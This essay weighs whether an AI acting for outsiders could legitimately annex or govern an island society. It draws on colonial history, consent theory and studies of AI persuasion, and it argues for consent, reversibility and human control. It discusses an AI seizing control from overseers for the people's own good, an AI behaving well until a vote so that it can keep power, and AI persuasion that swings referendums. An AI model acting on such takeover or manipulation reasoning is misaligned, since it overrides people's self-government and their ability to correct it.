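AI companies argued publicly over a version of this question in November 2026. In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Mills (2026) reported that some people at Anthropic and elsewhere think refusing to hand over control becomes irrational, and may even be unethical, once AI can cure diseases, prevent disasters or keep people from harming themselves better than any human can. For example, they think people should drive much less, if at all, when statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers.

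Mills attributed related views to Anthropic's Dario Amodei. In a February interview, Amodei said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps by standards derived from human values. He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions, and an Anthropic spokesperson pointed out that he has often argued for human control of AI.

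Other executives took the opposite side without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future and, according to Castro, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

On the day the report appeared, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he said no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He opposes letting AI govern people, but thinks that letting it complete a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, is often desirable and will save many lives. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human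 control without building anything different. Axios, which published Mills's article, stood by its reporting.

On these public statements, Amodei, Altman and Wang all oppose government by AI, and much of the remaining dispute is over where a task ends and government begins. Amodei's distinction works well for his own examples. Patients can refuse a cancer drug that an AI designed, and people who get into a self-driving car have chosen where to go. An AI that decided who had to take the drug would be governing, and so would one that distributed a country's resources, even if whoever assigned the work called it a task. On the island, the outsiders' AI could design the medicine and run a clinic at the council's request, and the council would still be the government as long as it could take the clinic back.

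The comparison with cars also gives less support to paternalism than it seems to. A government could restrict human driving to protect other people, without claiming to know what is good for the driver, but an islander who turns down a longer life endangers nobody else. Even if her refusal is irrational, that doesn't by itself give anyone the authority to overrule it.

### Instructions to current AI systems

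Microsoft has drafted a 37-page code of conduct that aims to keep humans in meaningful control of superintelligence and is due to guide the company's models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman called it a constitution of sorts (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). Its core message, according to KIRO 7's *Microsoft’s new ‘Humanist AI’ rules ban weapons, demand human control* (2026), is that people matter more than AI, which should support rather than replace them.

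THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) describes a draft code that puts human control ahead of an AI's capability, autonomy and task completion. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The code fits Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, in which Suleyman proposes systems that work on particular problems within limits and without a high degree of autonomy.

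Anthropic has its own constitution for Claude, and its spokesperson told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Both companies therefore rule out a model that seizes control from its overseers because it thinks it would do a better job. A model that followed either rule would not make itself guardian of the island against its overseers' wishes.

But the outsiders might order the annexation because they sincerely believe it would be good for the islanders, and an AI could carry out that order without breaking either rule. To protect the islanders from other people's paternalism, an AI would need a further instruction to give weight to the refusals of people it doesn't work for.

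## What happened when stronger powers ruled, absorbed or avoided weaker peoples

If the outsiders sincerely believe that annexation would be good for the islanders, they are making a prediction that we can compare with what happened to real peoples. Strong powers have often ruled weaker peoples or merged them together, and many claimed to be helping them. Economists and anthropologists have tried to measure how the weaker peoples fared.

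The effects of conquest are hard to measure because conquerors choose whom to conquer. An empire that takes the most fertile land will have rich provinces a century later even if it governs them badly. Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, in which something close to chance decided who ruled.

### Direct and indirect rule in India

The British governed much of India themselves but left about 45% of its area to hereditary Indian kings, according to Iyer's *Direct Versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India* (2010). The British controlled these kings' armies and foreign policy but mostly let them run their own schools, roads and taxes.

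After independence, the districts that the British had ruled directly had more irrigation, used more fertiliser and grew more per acre than the other districts. But they also had more rain and less barren land, so the British seem to have picked the better farmland, and direct rule may not explain the difference.

To get round this, Iyer used a policy of Lord Dalhousie, governor-general from 1848 to 1856. Earlier governors had often let a king without a natural heir adopt one. Dalhousie refused to recognise adopted heirs, and tried to annex the state whenever such a king died. During his term, kings died without a natural heir in eight states, covering 20 modern districts, and the British ended up with 16 of them. Of the other 161 districts that kings still ruled when he arrived, the British took 18. So a king's death without an heir raised the chance of annexation from about 11% to 80%,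 and it's hard to see how such a death could have affected the number of roads in 1991 except through annexation.

Iyer's comparison adjusted for geography and covered 163 districts in 71 states. The share of villages with a good road in 1981 and 1991 was 13.4 percentage points lower in districts where a king had died without an heir. Those deaths had raised the chance of direct rule by only 67 points, so the estimated effect of direct rule itself is 13.4 ÷ 0.67, or about 20 points. This is a large effect because only 43% of villages had such a road. By the same method, direct rule left 37% fewer villages with a middle school and 70% fewer with a small local health centre. In the early 1990s, poverty was nearly 40% higher in the directly ruled areas and infant mortality was 33% higher. The advantage in farming disappeared.

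The main weakness is that the finding depends heavily on eight deaths. Reassuringly, Iyer found no significant effect on public services overall from heirless deaths between 1858 and 1884, when the British had stopped annexing states. But when she compared only districts within the same modern Indian state, the overall shortfall linked to the eight deaths fell from 5.1 points to 1.3.

The damage also faded. *The Colonial Legacy in India* (Iyer and Weir, 2024) repeated the analysis with later censuses. The table gives its estimates, in percentage points, of how direct rule affected the share of villages with each facility.

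| Facility | 1991 | 2001 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle school | −8.8 | −8.0 | −0.6 |
| High school | −6.8 | −4.2 | −8.1 |
| Local health centre | −6.3 | −5.0 | −2.9 |
| Road | −20.4 | −10.4 | +0.6 |

None of the estimates for 2001 or 2011 is statistically significant, and Iyer and Weir conclude that the gaps had closed by 2001. That seems a little early for middle schools, where the estimate had barely changed but had become less precise. By 2011 the gaps in middle schools and roads do seem to have closed. Iyer and Weir credit government programmes that aimed to equalise access. They also report that other researchers have found some advantages in the directly ruled areas on other outcomes, including more private investment and less inequality between castes.

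Iyer suggests that the kings may have governed better because of their incentives. A typical state had four or five kings between 1858 and 1947, so each ruled long enough to see a school built and filled. In 1936, two-thirds of British district officers had held their posts for less than a year. The British usually just transferred officers who performed badly, but they deposed kings in 21 of the 71 states. In later years, areas whose king had been deposed for misrule did no better than areas that had been under direct rule. Lighter taxes don't explain the kings' better record, because they collected 3.42 rupees per person in the 1890s, compared with 2.47 in British areas.

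This doesn't support leaving weaker peoples entirely alone. The kings answered to a foreign power that could remove them, which is domination in Pettit's sense, and the threat of removal may have improved their behaviour. The foreign power also wasn't an impartial judge of misrule. In 1848 Dalhousie wrote privately that the kingdom of Oudh was "on the highroad to be taken under our management", and he later annexed it, giving its ruler's bad government as the reason.

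Iyer compares two degrees of British control, so we can't infer from her results how India would have done without the British. For the island, her results are most relevant to the choice between replacing the council and supervising it. An AI that took over the hospitals would need at least as strong a reason to run them well as the council has.

### Longer rule and richer islands

In *Colonialism and Modern Income*, however, Feyrer and Sacerdote (2007) studied 81 islands in the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans and found that each extra century as a colony went with 42% higher income per person in 2000 and with lower infant mortality.

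Feyrer and Sacerdote used wind patterns to test whether Europeans had simply taken the best islands first. Sailing ships found and revisited islands on steady winds more easily, so those islands tended to become colonies sooner, but hardly any ship needs the wind today. When Feyrer and Sacerdote used only the differences in colonial history that wind could predict, the estimate rose to 67% per century.

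Wind predicts colonial history rather weakly, though. The usual measure of how strong such a prediction is comes to 6.0 here, and economists generally want at least 10 before they trust this kind of estimate. Bertram (2007), in *Reappraising the Legacy of Colonialism*, also mentions an objection that a good wind is a natural advantage, since it would have brought trade and a port to an island early on, whoever governed it.

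Bertram found serious errors in the data behind an earlier version of the paper. The data gave the Cook Islands, which supplied ten of the 80 observations, 13 years of colonial rule, although New Zealand ruled them from 1901 to 1965. They also gave Futuna in the Pacific and Mayotte in the Indian Ocean the same income, $21,776 per person, although the usual figures for both are between $2,000 and $4,000. Both kinds of error make colonial rule look better. Feyrer and Sacerdote corrected at least one similar case, the island of Niue, in their 2007 draft, and defended the use of islands in a published reply to Bertram. Bertram thought the best support for their thesis came from outside the islands, where they found the same pattern in a separate set of larger countries.

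These results contradict Iyer's less directly than they seem to, because she compares direct rule with indirect rule, while Feyrer and Sacerdote compare longer rule with shorter rule. Feyrer and Sacerdote (2009) explain that every island in their data was a colony at some time, so they can't say how an island would have done if it had never been colonized. They also found that years under the United States, Britain, France or the Netherlands were associated with higher incomes than years under Spain or Portugal, and that years after 1700 did more good than earlier ones.

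A defender of annexation could reasonably argue from this last result that if more enlightened rulers left better results, a far more enlightened one might leave excellent ones. But some of the benefit may not have come from government. Islands that were still colonies in 2000 were much richer than the others, and Bertram attributes the wealth of such territories to aid, access to the larger country's labour market and special opportunities that come with their legal status. The outsiders could offer the islanders money and work visas without abolishing the council.

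### Who was left to benefit

A more basic problem with using current incomes to judge annexation is that they leave out the people who did not survive it. Feyrer and Sacerdote report that about 60,000 Taino lived in Puerto Rico when the Spanish began to colonise it in 1505. By 1515 there were 14,400, and by 1530 there were 1,500. Tens of thousands of Arawaks had lived in Jamaica, but none were left when the British took the island in 1655.

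Suppose settlers with three times the islanders' income replace nearly the whole population. The island's average income almost triples, although no islander has gained anything and most of them are dead. A study of only the current residents would show a large improvement.

Feyrer and Sacerdote acknowledge this, saying that they measure the living standards of the islands' current residents and that Pacific islanders since first contact may have been worse off overall than they would have been without that contact. They also found that heavily settled islands had about twice the income of the rest. They suggest that settlers may have brought skills and better institutions, but the finding also means that on many islands the people who became rich were mostly not the people the empire absorbed.

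An AI would presumably not work anyone to death in a gold mine, but it could make a milder version of the same error if it judged its rule by an average. It could raise the island's life expectancy by admitting healthy immigrants, or its average happiness by creating millions of contented digital minds there. To learn whether annexation had benefited the islanders, it would have to follow the original ten million people and their children, including any who left.

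### Forced merger

A stronger power can also force several weaker peoples together and leave them to govern themselves jointly. The United States did this in the nineteenth century when it put separate bands of the same Native American tribe on one reservation. The bands usually shared a language and customs, but many had never shared a government.

In *Forced Coexistence and Economic Development*, Dippel (2014) found that reservations that combined several bands are 30% poorer today than those that did not. He identified the forced mergers by combining anthropologists' records of how politically united each tribe had been with historical information on which bands went to each reservation (Dippel 2011, an earlier version of the paper). He did not count tribes that were already united before they moved.

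The gap remains when Dippel compares merged and unmerged reservations of the same tribe, so it can't be explained only by some tribes being poorer than others. He also used nineteenth-century mining rushes, which gave the government a reason to clear more land and crowd more bands together. But officials didn't assign bands at random, and they may have merged the ones that were already weakest. Every reservation in the study was also subject to the federal government, so Dippel's result is about already subordinate bands losing their separate governments.

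Dippel attributes the gap to lasting divisions between the bands, which worsened local government and, in turn, conditions for business. Because the trouble came from relations among the merged people, it might have arisen even if the officials in Washington had been wise and kind. An AI that merged the island with three of its neighbours, to run one health service instead of four, could create similar divisions.

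Some forced mergers went less badly than others. In the sixteenth century, Spain forcibly resettled the native peoples of Peru and put different ethnic groups together. *Ethnic Diversity, Historical Economic Exchange, and Development* (Artiles, 2026) found that places that combined diverse groups do better today if those groups had already exchanged crops. Artiles concludes that such experience can soften the harm that diversity often does to development. So an AI that wanted neighbouring societies to unite might do better to help them trade first, and it would also find out whether they wanted to unite.

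### Self-government and suicide

Income leaves out much of what people lose with their independence. *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada's First Nations* (Chandler and Lalonde, 1998) examined youth suicide among the almost 200 First Nations bands in British Columbia from 1987 to 1992. Some bands had rates far above the national average, while in many others no young person died by suicide in those years.

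Chandler and Lalonde recorded whether each band had a measure of self-government, a long-standing claim to its land, facilities for its own culture, and control over its schools, its health services, and its police and fire services. Bands with more of these tended to have lower youth suicide rates. Self-government had the strongest association. Communities with it had about 18 suicides per 100,000 young people a year, compared with 121 in communities without it.

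*Cultural Continuity as a Protective Factor Against Suicide in First Nations Youth* describes these markers as signs that a community had taken steps to preserve its past and secure control of its future. Its explanation is that young people are at greater risk of suicide when they can't see themselves or their people as continuing through time. Data for 1993 to 2000 showed a similar pattern.

The bands are small, so their death rates need careful interpretation. If a band has 100 young people and the true rate is 121 deaths per 100,000 per year, we would expect about 0.6 deaths over five years, and more than half of such bands would have none by chance alone. Pooling the bands reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

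It is also unclear what causes what. A community that is richer, less remote or already doing well for other reasons may find it easier to win self-government, take over its school and prevent suicide. No accident like a king's death without an heir decided which bands governed themselves. Because Chandler and Lalonde compared communities, we also can't infer that the young people who died were the ones who felt cut off from their culture. I would therefore treat the study as a reason to think that self-rule may protect people, not as an estimate of how many lives it saves.

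### Contact with isolated peoples

In the Amazon, even friendly first contact has often been deadly. *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014) uses repeated censuses of 238 surviving indigenous populations in Brazil. All of them suffered high death rates during and shortly after contact, but most were growing again within ten years.

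The sample includes only surviving peoples. Those that died out completely have no later census, so the worst outcomes are missing. Population recovery can also obscure earlier deaths. Suppose contact kills 500 of a people of 1,000, and the population then grows by 3% a year. It regains its old size after about 23 years and reaches about 1,600 after 40.

*Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) covers 117 epidemics in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008. The epidemics killed more than 11,000 people, and measles, influenza and malaria caused three-quarters of them. Death rates fell over time and with the number of years a society had been in peaceful contact with outsiders.

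How much better medicine could have helped depends on why people died. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* describes two rival explanations for the collapse of indigenous populations. One is that people had no inherited resistance to European diseases, and the other is that disease was one of several causes, along with war, killings, poor sanitation and falling birth rates. An AI with good vaccines could make up for much of the missing resistance. But if it cured measles while disrupting how people fed and sheltered themselves, it would repeat the kind of harm described in the second explanation.

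### Should outsiders make contact?

Brazil used to force contact on isolated peoples as official policy. According to Survival International's *A Dangerous Controversy*, the results were so destructive that the country's indigenous affairs department, FUNAI, switched in the late 1980s to protecting their land and leaving them alone. *Are isolated indigenous populations headed toward extinction* (Walker et al., 2016) reports that at least 50 groups in lowland South America remain isolated. Brazil, Colombia and Peru avoid contacting such groups except in emergencies.

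In 2015 the anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill challenged this policy in a *Science* editorial, *Protecting isolated tribes*. They argued that isolation already fails because these groups occasionally meet outsiders and catch their diseases with no doctor nearby. Walker told VICE News that people were "going extinct while the world watches". He and Hill recommended controlled contact, with food and medical treatment available around the clock.

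FUNAI rejected the proposal in an open letter signed by 18 experts, as Jo Griffin reported for the Thomson Reuters Foundation. Survival International replied that the contacts Walker and Hill had chosen as good examples had killed many people. It also denied that isolated peoples are bound to die out.

Part of this dispute is about how many people die in groups that outsiders leave alone. Nobody knows, and the deaths are very hard to count without visiting. Smithsonian Magazine's *Protecting the World's Last Isolated Communities From Above* describes how Walker used satellite images to measure gardens and count huts in 29 villages. The images can show that a village has shrunk or moved, though probably not why.

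The other part is about what isolated people want. Forest Peoples Programme's *Controlled contact or leave them alone* criticises Walker and Hill for assuming that these groups would eagerly accept contact once they knew that nobody would enslave or massacre them. Nobody can check what these groups would want if they knew more, and the same problem arose on the island. But Walker and Hill have a point. If people hide because outsiders once shot at their grandparents, their hiding is better evidence that they fear violence than that they would refuse a vaccine.

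*Some Isolated Tribes in the Amazon Are Initiating Contact* (Wallace, 2015) describes how members of the Txapanawa approached Brazilian officials on the bank of the Envira River. To protect groups that stay away without abandoning those that come out, a no-contact policy has to allow for such approaches and have doctors ready to come when people ask for them.

Unlike outsiders contacting isolated peoples, the AI can ask the island's council a question without the risk of spreading measles, so it has much less excuse for guessing at the answer. The isolated peoples are a closer match for a society that an AI could damage merely by revealing itself, perhaps because its people would stop trusting their own judgement. In that case the AI might do best to guard the society's surroundings and let its people initiate contact.

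### What a better ruler would change

None of these rulers was both benevolent and highly competent. Someone who favours annexation can therefore argue that history shows bad government by greedy or ignorant people, and that an aligned AI would be neither. This is a fair reply to some of the evidence, since an AI need not move its administrators every year, as the British did in India, and could treat diseases that killed thousands of people in the Amazon.

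That reply is weaker where the harm didn't depend on the ruler's faults. Native American bands could resent sharing a government even if federal officials meant well. If young people suffer when their community loses control of its future, efficient hospitals might not relieve that suffering. And an AI that nobody can remove wouldn't face the threat of removal that seems to have restrained some kings in India.

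The reply also leaves the case for annexation without historical support. If past empires were too different from an AI for their failures to count as evidence, their successes don't count either, including the islands that grew rich under longer rule. The outsiders would be relying on their beliefs about their own AI, and Dalhousie presumably held similarly favorable beliefs about British administration.

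Even perfect income data would settle only part of the question. Bertram notes that independence may have brought small islands political and psychological gains while slowing their economic growth. If so, an economist can estimate how much income independence cost, but the islanders have to decide whether it was worth it. Some peoples might gladly give up their own government to double their income, while others would refuse any amount of money.

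## What valid consent to incorporation would require

If some islanders would trade their council for longer lives, the AI could ask them. Governments once faced a similar question about their colonies, and in December 1960 the United Nations adopted two resolutions on how to answer it.

### The rules for ending colonial rule

In Resolution 1514, the *Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* (1960), the UN General Assembly declared that all peoples have a right to self-determination, and that colonial powers must hand over government in line with the people's freely expressed wishes. It added that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparation "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence".

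Resolution 1541, the UN General Assembly's *Principles which should guide Members in determining whether or not an obligation exists* (1960), followed a day later. Under its principles, a colony can reach full self-government in three ways:

- Independence: the territory becomes a sovereign state.
- Free association: the territory's people choose to link it to an independent state. They write their own internal constitution and stay free to change the relationship later by democratic means.
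- Integration: the territory becomes part of an independent state. Both peoples have equal citizenship and an equal chance to take part in every level of government.

The conditions for integration are stricter than the others. The territory must already have free political institutions and long practice in governing itself, or at least what the Assembly called an advanced stage of self-government. Its people must know how their status will change and must express their wishes in an impartial vote open to every adult. The Assembly probably asked for more because integration, unlike free association, does not guarantee that people can change their minds.

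Renaming a territory doesn't count as integrating it. Portugal called Angola and Mozambique overseas provinces, but the UN General Assembly still classed them as non-self-governing in its next resolution.

The island is already independent, so these rules apply to it only by analogy. But they would rule out arguing both that the islanders are too incompetent to govern themselves and that their vote for annexation can be relied on. Under the rules, incompetence is a reason to doubt a vote for integration but not a reason to withhold independence.

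Equality would also be hard to achieve. Each islander would need as much say as each outsider over what the AI does and how its makers retrain it. If the AI governed both peoples by itself, they would equally have no say, but the Assembly required effective participation as well as equal status.

### Why benefits didn't make colonial rule right

Ypi argues in *What's Wrong with Colonialism* that consent matters even if a people gains from being ruled, because colonial rule creates a political association that denies some of its members equal and reciprocal terms. The terms can be unequal in how the association began or in how it runs, so an annexation that nobody agreed to is wrong even if the new rulers treat everyone equally afterwards. Ypi compares such an annexation to a second forced marriage, arranged by parents who regret forcing you into a miserable first one. The new husband is richer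 and more sophisticated, and may well be an improvement, but you had no say in either marriage.

Ypi also thinks that peoples who meet have a duty to form fair associations, so the islanders could be wrong to refuse a fair offer. Even if they did refuse, the outsiders would have to keep negotiating in good faith and couldn't use force.

In *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism*, Valentini doubts that this account works. Suppose Sweden peacefully takes over Canada, governs it justly and gives every Canadian a vote. If this is wrong because individual Canadians didn't consent, then Sweden also wrongs its own anarchists, and nearly every government is colonial. If it is wrong because Canada as a body didn't consent, then a tyrannical state could veto a takeover that its subjects wanted, and the state would matter more than the people in it.

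Valentini condemns actual colonialism for its violence, racism and exploitation, but concludes that all cases of colonialism share no further procedural wrong. Our unease about the Swedish takeover may even be mistaken, because real takeovers are so often brutal that we have learned to object to all of them. This is a serious challenge to anyone who opposes annexation by an aligned AI, since such an AI might be the first conqueror to avoid brutality.

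Valentini does leave open that taking over a reasonably just society could wrong its members, and the political philosopher Anna Stilz suggests one reason why. In *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (2015), she imagines that France annexed Libya in 2011, governed it well and gave all Libyans full voting rights. As "takers", or recipients of government's benefits, the Libyans would have little to complain about. But people are also "makers" of their institutions, because they sustain them by obeying laws, paying taxes and cooperating with officials. When most of them do this willingly, they can see the state as their joint creation. A foreign ruler takes this joint creation from them even if it governs just as well.

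On Stilz's view, a state's claim to rule depends on protecting basic rights and on a wide majority of its people affirming it. Not everyone cares about affirming their state, however. Einstein reportedly said that his allegiance to a government was a business matter, like a relationship with a life insurance company. A population that shared his attitude would lose little by annexation.

This account seems to fit the island best, because it explains why the council matters without making the council more important than the islanders. It also explains why the islanders' consent would matter, since people who willingly join a larger state can go on being makers there.

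Ritwik Agrawal and Allen Buchanan argue that the fundamental wrong of colonialism is that it denies autonomy to the colonised. *What Is (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism* (2026) replies that Ypi and Stilz were asking a different question, which is what is wrong with colonialism as such. That second question is more pressing for an AI that might rule gently.

### Information

Consent requires people to know what they are agreeing to. The Treaty of Waitangi, which Maori chiefs signed with Britain in 1840, set out different agreements in English and Maori. The chiefs ceded sovereignty in the English text, but in the Maori text, as Ypi recounts, they gave up the government of their land and kept the unqualified exercise of their chieftainship, which is close to what we would call sovereignty.

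The islanders would be learning about the deal from an AI that works for the other side and may be extremely persuasive. That is a problem even though the AI could translate every clause perfectly and describe the likely results of annexation well enough to meet the informed-consent standard for hospital patients.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how persuasive 19 language models were on 707 political issues, in experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. Compared with a control group, the average version of the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and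 instructions would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who had initially disagreed. In a follow-up with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month.

The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with facts, or claims that sounded like facts. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. The most persuasive versions made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% of these were inaccurate. The average version made between five and six, with 16% inaccurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to argue from information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%.

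Ordering a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so the false claims may have been a by-product. A rule against lying would make what the islanders were told more accurate, but an honest AI might still persuade them about as well as a careless one.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes, but AI still moved opinion 4.6 points more than they did. Of the people who started out opposed, 48% ended up in favour after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

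Suppose 60% of islanders oppose annexation and each of them has one such conversation. Support would rise from 40% to about 69% at the AI's rate of conversion and to between 54% and 60% at the human rates, so good human campaigners could win this vote too. But these figures assume that no supporter changes sides and that nobody argues for the council. The experiments also concerned ordinary policy questions, and people presumably hold firmer views about whether their country should exist.

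A change of opinion may not lead to a change in behaviour either. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that AI could get people to sign real petitions and donate money, but found no evidence that its effects on attitudes were correlated with its effects on behaviour. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment in which two months of covert persuasion had only about a tenth of the effect of a single open conversation. So far, there is more reason to worry about an AI that openly campaigns for annexation than about one that slips hints into everyday chats. But the outsiders' AI would be far more capable than the models in these studies, so the small effects shouldn't reassure the islanders much.

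### Pressure and alternatives

Before they voted, the islanders would need good reason to think that the AI would accept a no. Ypi argues that an offer is more like a threat if the stronger party could impose it by force. Taken literally, this would mean that the AI could never make the islanders a valid offer, because it could always take the island. That seems too strict, since you can validly sell your bicycle to a neighbour who could easily have stolen it, as long as you have good reason to think that he would have accepted a no.

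Valid consent would also require the AI to stop asking at some point. If each annual referendum had an independent 10% chance of a yes, the chance of at least one yes in ten years would be about 65%. The true figure would probably be lower because opinions carry over from one year to the next, but an AI that keeps asking until it gets a yes has clearly rigged the process.

Valid consent depends just as much on what happens if the islanders refuse. If the AI offers its medicine only to people it governs, they must choose between their council and 60 more years of life. Many would say yes to get the medicine, so we would learn very little from their answer about what they thought of annexation. Ypi describes a similar problem with colonial treaties, which many peoples negotiated after coming to depend on goods that Europeans had introduced, such as alcohol and guns. The AI should offer the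 medicine separately, unless it can't supply it without governing the islanders.

The options on the ballot can also distort the result. Stilz cites Hawaii as a conquered territory whose people came to accept the union, since 93% voted for statehood. But voters were deciding whether Hawaii should become a state immediately, and independence wasn't an option. The vote is good evidence that people preferred statehood to remaining a territory, but much weaker evidence that they preferred it to regaining independence.

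### Dissenters and descendants

The outsiders might propose one referendum for everybody. Stilz considers this for France and Libya, which together would have had about 72 million people, some 6 million of them Libyan. If turnout were equal in both countries, annexation could pass with 92% support even if every Libyan voted against it, so the islanders' votes would have to be counted separately.

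But then the 200,000 who want to leave could ask for a separate count. UN General Assembly resolution 1514 condemned attempts to break up a country's national unity, which favours counting the island as a whole. Stilz is more open to such minorities if they live together in one area, have representative institutions and have felt alienated for a long time. The 200,000 wouldn't qualify if they are scattered across the island.

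Requiring everyone's consent would make any agreement impossible, because somebody among ten million people will always refuse. A majority can reasonably dissolve institutions it shares with the minority, much as it could replace the council with a president. But it can't consent to medical treatment on behalf of someone who doesn't want it, or let the AI alter that person's mind. So the vote could at most give the AI the council's powers, and dissenters would still need some way to opt out.

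The vote would also bind people who weren't born yet. Every constitution does this, and Ypi compares citizens to children, who don't choose their household but will eventually run it. The comparison fails if the AI never hands over control. Ypi and Stilz both accept that later generations can make an imposed union legitimate by coming to endorse it. However, Stilz gives no weight to endorsement that comes from fear or indoctrination, and the AI would have run the schools. If the islanders' grandchildren said they were happy, we would want to know whether they had heard the case for independence from anyone who believed in it.

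### Reversibility

People can validly make some irreversible choices, such as having an operation or selling a family home. Giving up the power to make future choices is different, because a single act of consent gives someone else authority over every later decision. Valentini describes a slave who agreed to serve a kind master and is no worse off for it, and notes that many people would still object to the arrangement.

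Annexation would put the islanders in a similar position unless they could undo it. A treaty clause letting them leave wouldn't be enough if they had lost the skills to govern themselves by the time they invoked it. They would also have to be able to decide to restore the council even with the AI free to argue against it.

### What survives a merger

An irreversible merger would be less worrying if it destroyed nothing important. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is the memories, intentions and character traits that link you psychologically to some future person. These links come in degrees, and Parfit thought they mattered more than whether that person would strictly be you.

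Parfit also imagined two people fusing into one. If one always votes Labour and the other Conservative, the resulting person might be a floating voter. Parfit denied that this had to be as bad as death, since much of both people would carry on.

Ordinary annexation wouldn't fuse anybody. All ten million islanders would keep their memories and characters, and lose only their council. That can still be a loss. In Stilz's example, a professor who skips faculty meetings and can't name the deans might still be upset if the university merged with another one, even on the same terms of employment.

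Parfit's approach suggests that the islanders should ask how much of what they value in their institutions would continue. Losing their council might not matter much if their courts, language and control over taxes all survived, but keeping the council's name would not make up for losing all three. Relative size matters too, because if the outsiders' country has 990 million people and everyone's vote counts equally, the islanders will cast 1% of the votes. The merged country would then go on much as the outsiders' country had before, whereas Parfit's two voters met halfway.

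Parfit discussed a club that stops meeting. Years later, its members start one with the same name and rules. He thought the question of whether this was the same club was empty, because we could know everything that had happened without knowing the answer. Likewise, if the islanders restored their council, they would need to worry about whether it could still do what people had valued it for, rather than whether it was really the old one.

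If an islander merged more closely with the AI by joining minds with it, the merged being might say afterwards that it was delighted, but some of that delight would come from the AI. Its approval would be poor evidence that the islander had chosen well, so the islander's consent would have to be sound before the merger. The same applies if the outsiders' AI absorbed the island's administrative AI, and in that case the council, as the administrative AI's principal, would also have to agree.

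### Trials, advisers and looser ties

The islanders could begin with a trial. The AI might run the hospitals in one district for five years while the local managers kept their jobs and their skills. Control would return to the council automatically unless the islanders voted to extend the arrangement. They would learn how well the AI ran hospitals, but less about how it would behave as a permanent ruler, since an AI that wanted to stay would have good reason to behave well until the vote.

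A delay between campaigning and voting would weaken the effect of persuasion. If the most persuasive AI moved opinion by 15.9 points and the effect faded as it did for GPT-4o, about six points would remain after a month without campaigning. Stilz recommends looking for lasting majorities across a series of votes with high turnout. If a fluke yes had a 10% chance each time and the votes were independent, three in a row would have a 0.1% chance. But if the votes were spread over ten years and the medicine had to wait for the result, about 1.67 million islanders would die in the meantime, which is another reason to supply the medicine first.

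Independent advisers could check the AI's claims. Human advisers might struggle to keep up. When Hackenburg and colleagues coached debaters to face an AI that had beaten them, the debaters didn't become significantly more persuasive. But when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The islanders could insist on the same limits during a referendum. They could also have their own AI adviser, ideally one that came from a different developer and acted for the council. If the two AIs disagreed, most islanders couldn't tell which was right, but the disagreement would give them a reason to wait.

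Free association would avoid much of the difficulty. The island could keep its own constitution, let the AI run its hospitals and guard its waters, and end the arrangement by a vote. Calling the arrangement free association wouldn't guarantee that the islanders kept this control. Ypi points out that some former French colonies became independent but still depend on France in almost all economic and political matters. The people of Martinique, by contrast, are full French citizens with seats in parliament, and Ypi sees no current injustice there. Still, the islanders would be committing to much less under free association than under incorporation, and agreeing by mistake would do less damage. If the AI can provide its medicine on those terms, the outsiders would have to explain what the islanders stood to gain by giving up their council as well.

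## Helping without creating dependence

Under free association, the islanders could vote to end the AI's help, but the vote would give them little real choice if they could no longer manage without that help. An AI that wants the islanders to keep governing themselves has to consider when its help should stop and what they might be losing while they are glad to have it.

### Help with a target

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the American philosopher John Rawls set out eight principles for relations between peoples. The last is a duty to assist other peoples whose conditions prevent them from having "a just or decent political and social regime". Such societies may be poor, but Rawls thought their main problem was a lack of skills, knowledge or a political culture that protects people's rights. The aim is to help a society run its own affairs decently, and the duty ends once it can, even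 if it is still much poorer than its helpers.

According to Drew's notes, Rawls thought that a people with good institutions can make itself richer if it wants to. Suppose two peoples start equally rich, and one chooses to work and save while the other chooses a slower life. Rawls found it wrong to tax the first to benefit the second. A principle that aimed at equality would continue that tax as long as one people had less.

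An AI that helped whenever its help brought any benefit would never stop. After improving the islanders' medicine, it could improve their harbour, then their schools, then the way they bring up their children. It would never have a reason to hand back the hospitals, because however good the local managers became, the AI would still do the job slightly better. If its target were instead for the islanders to run the hospitals well enough, it would leave once they could.

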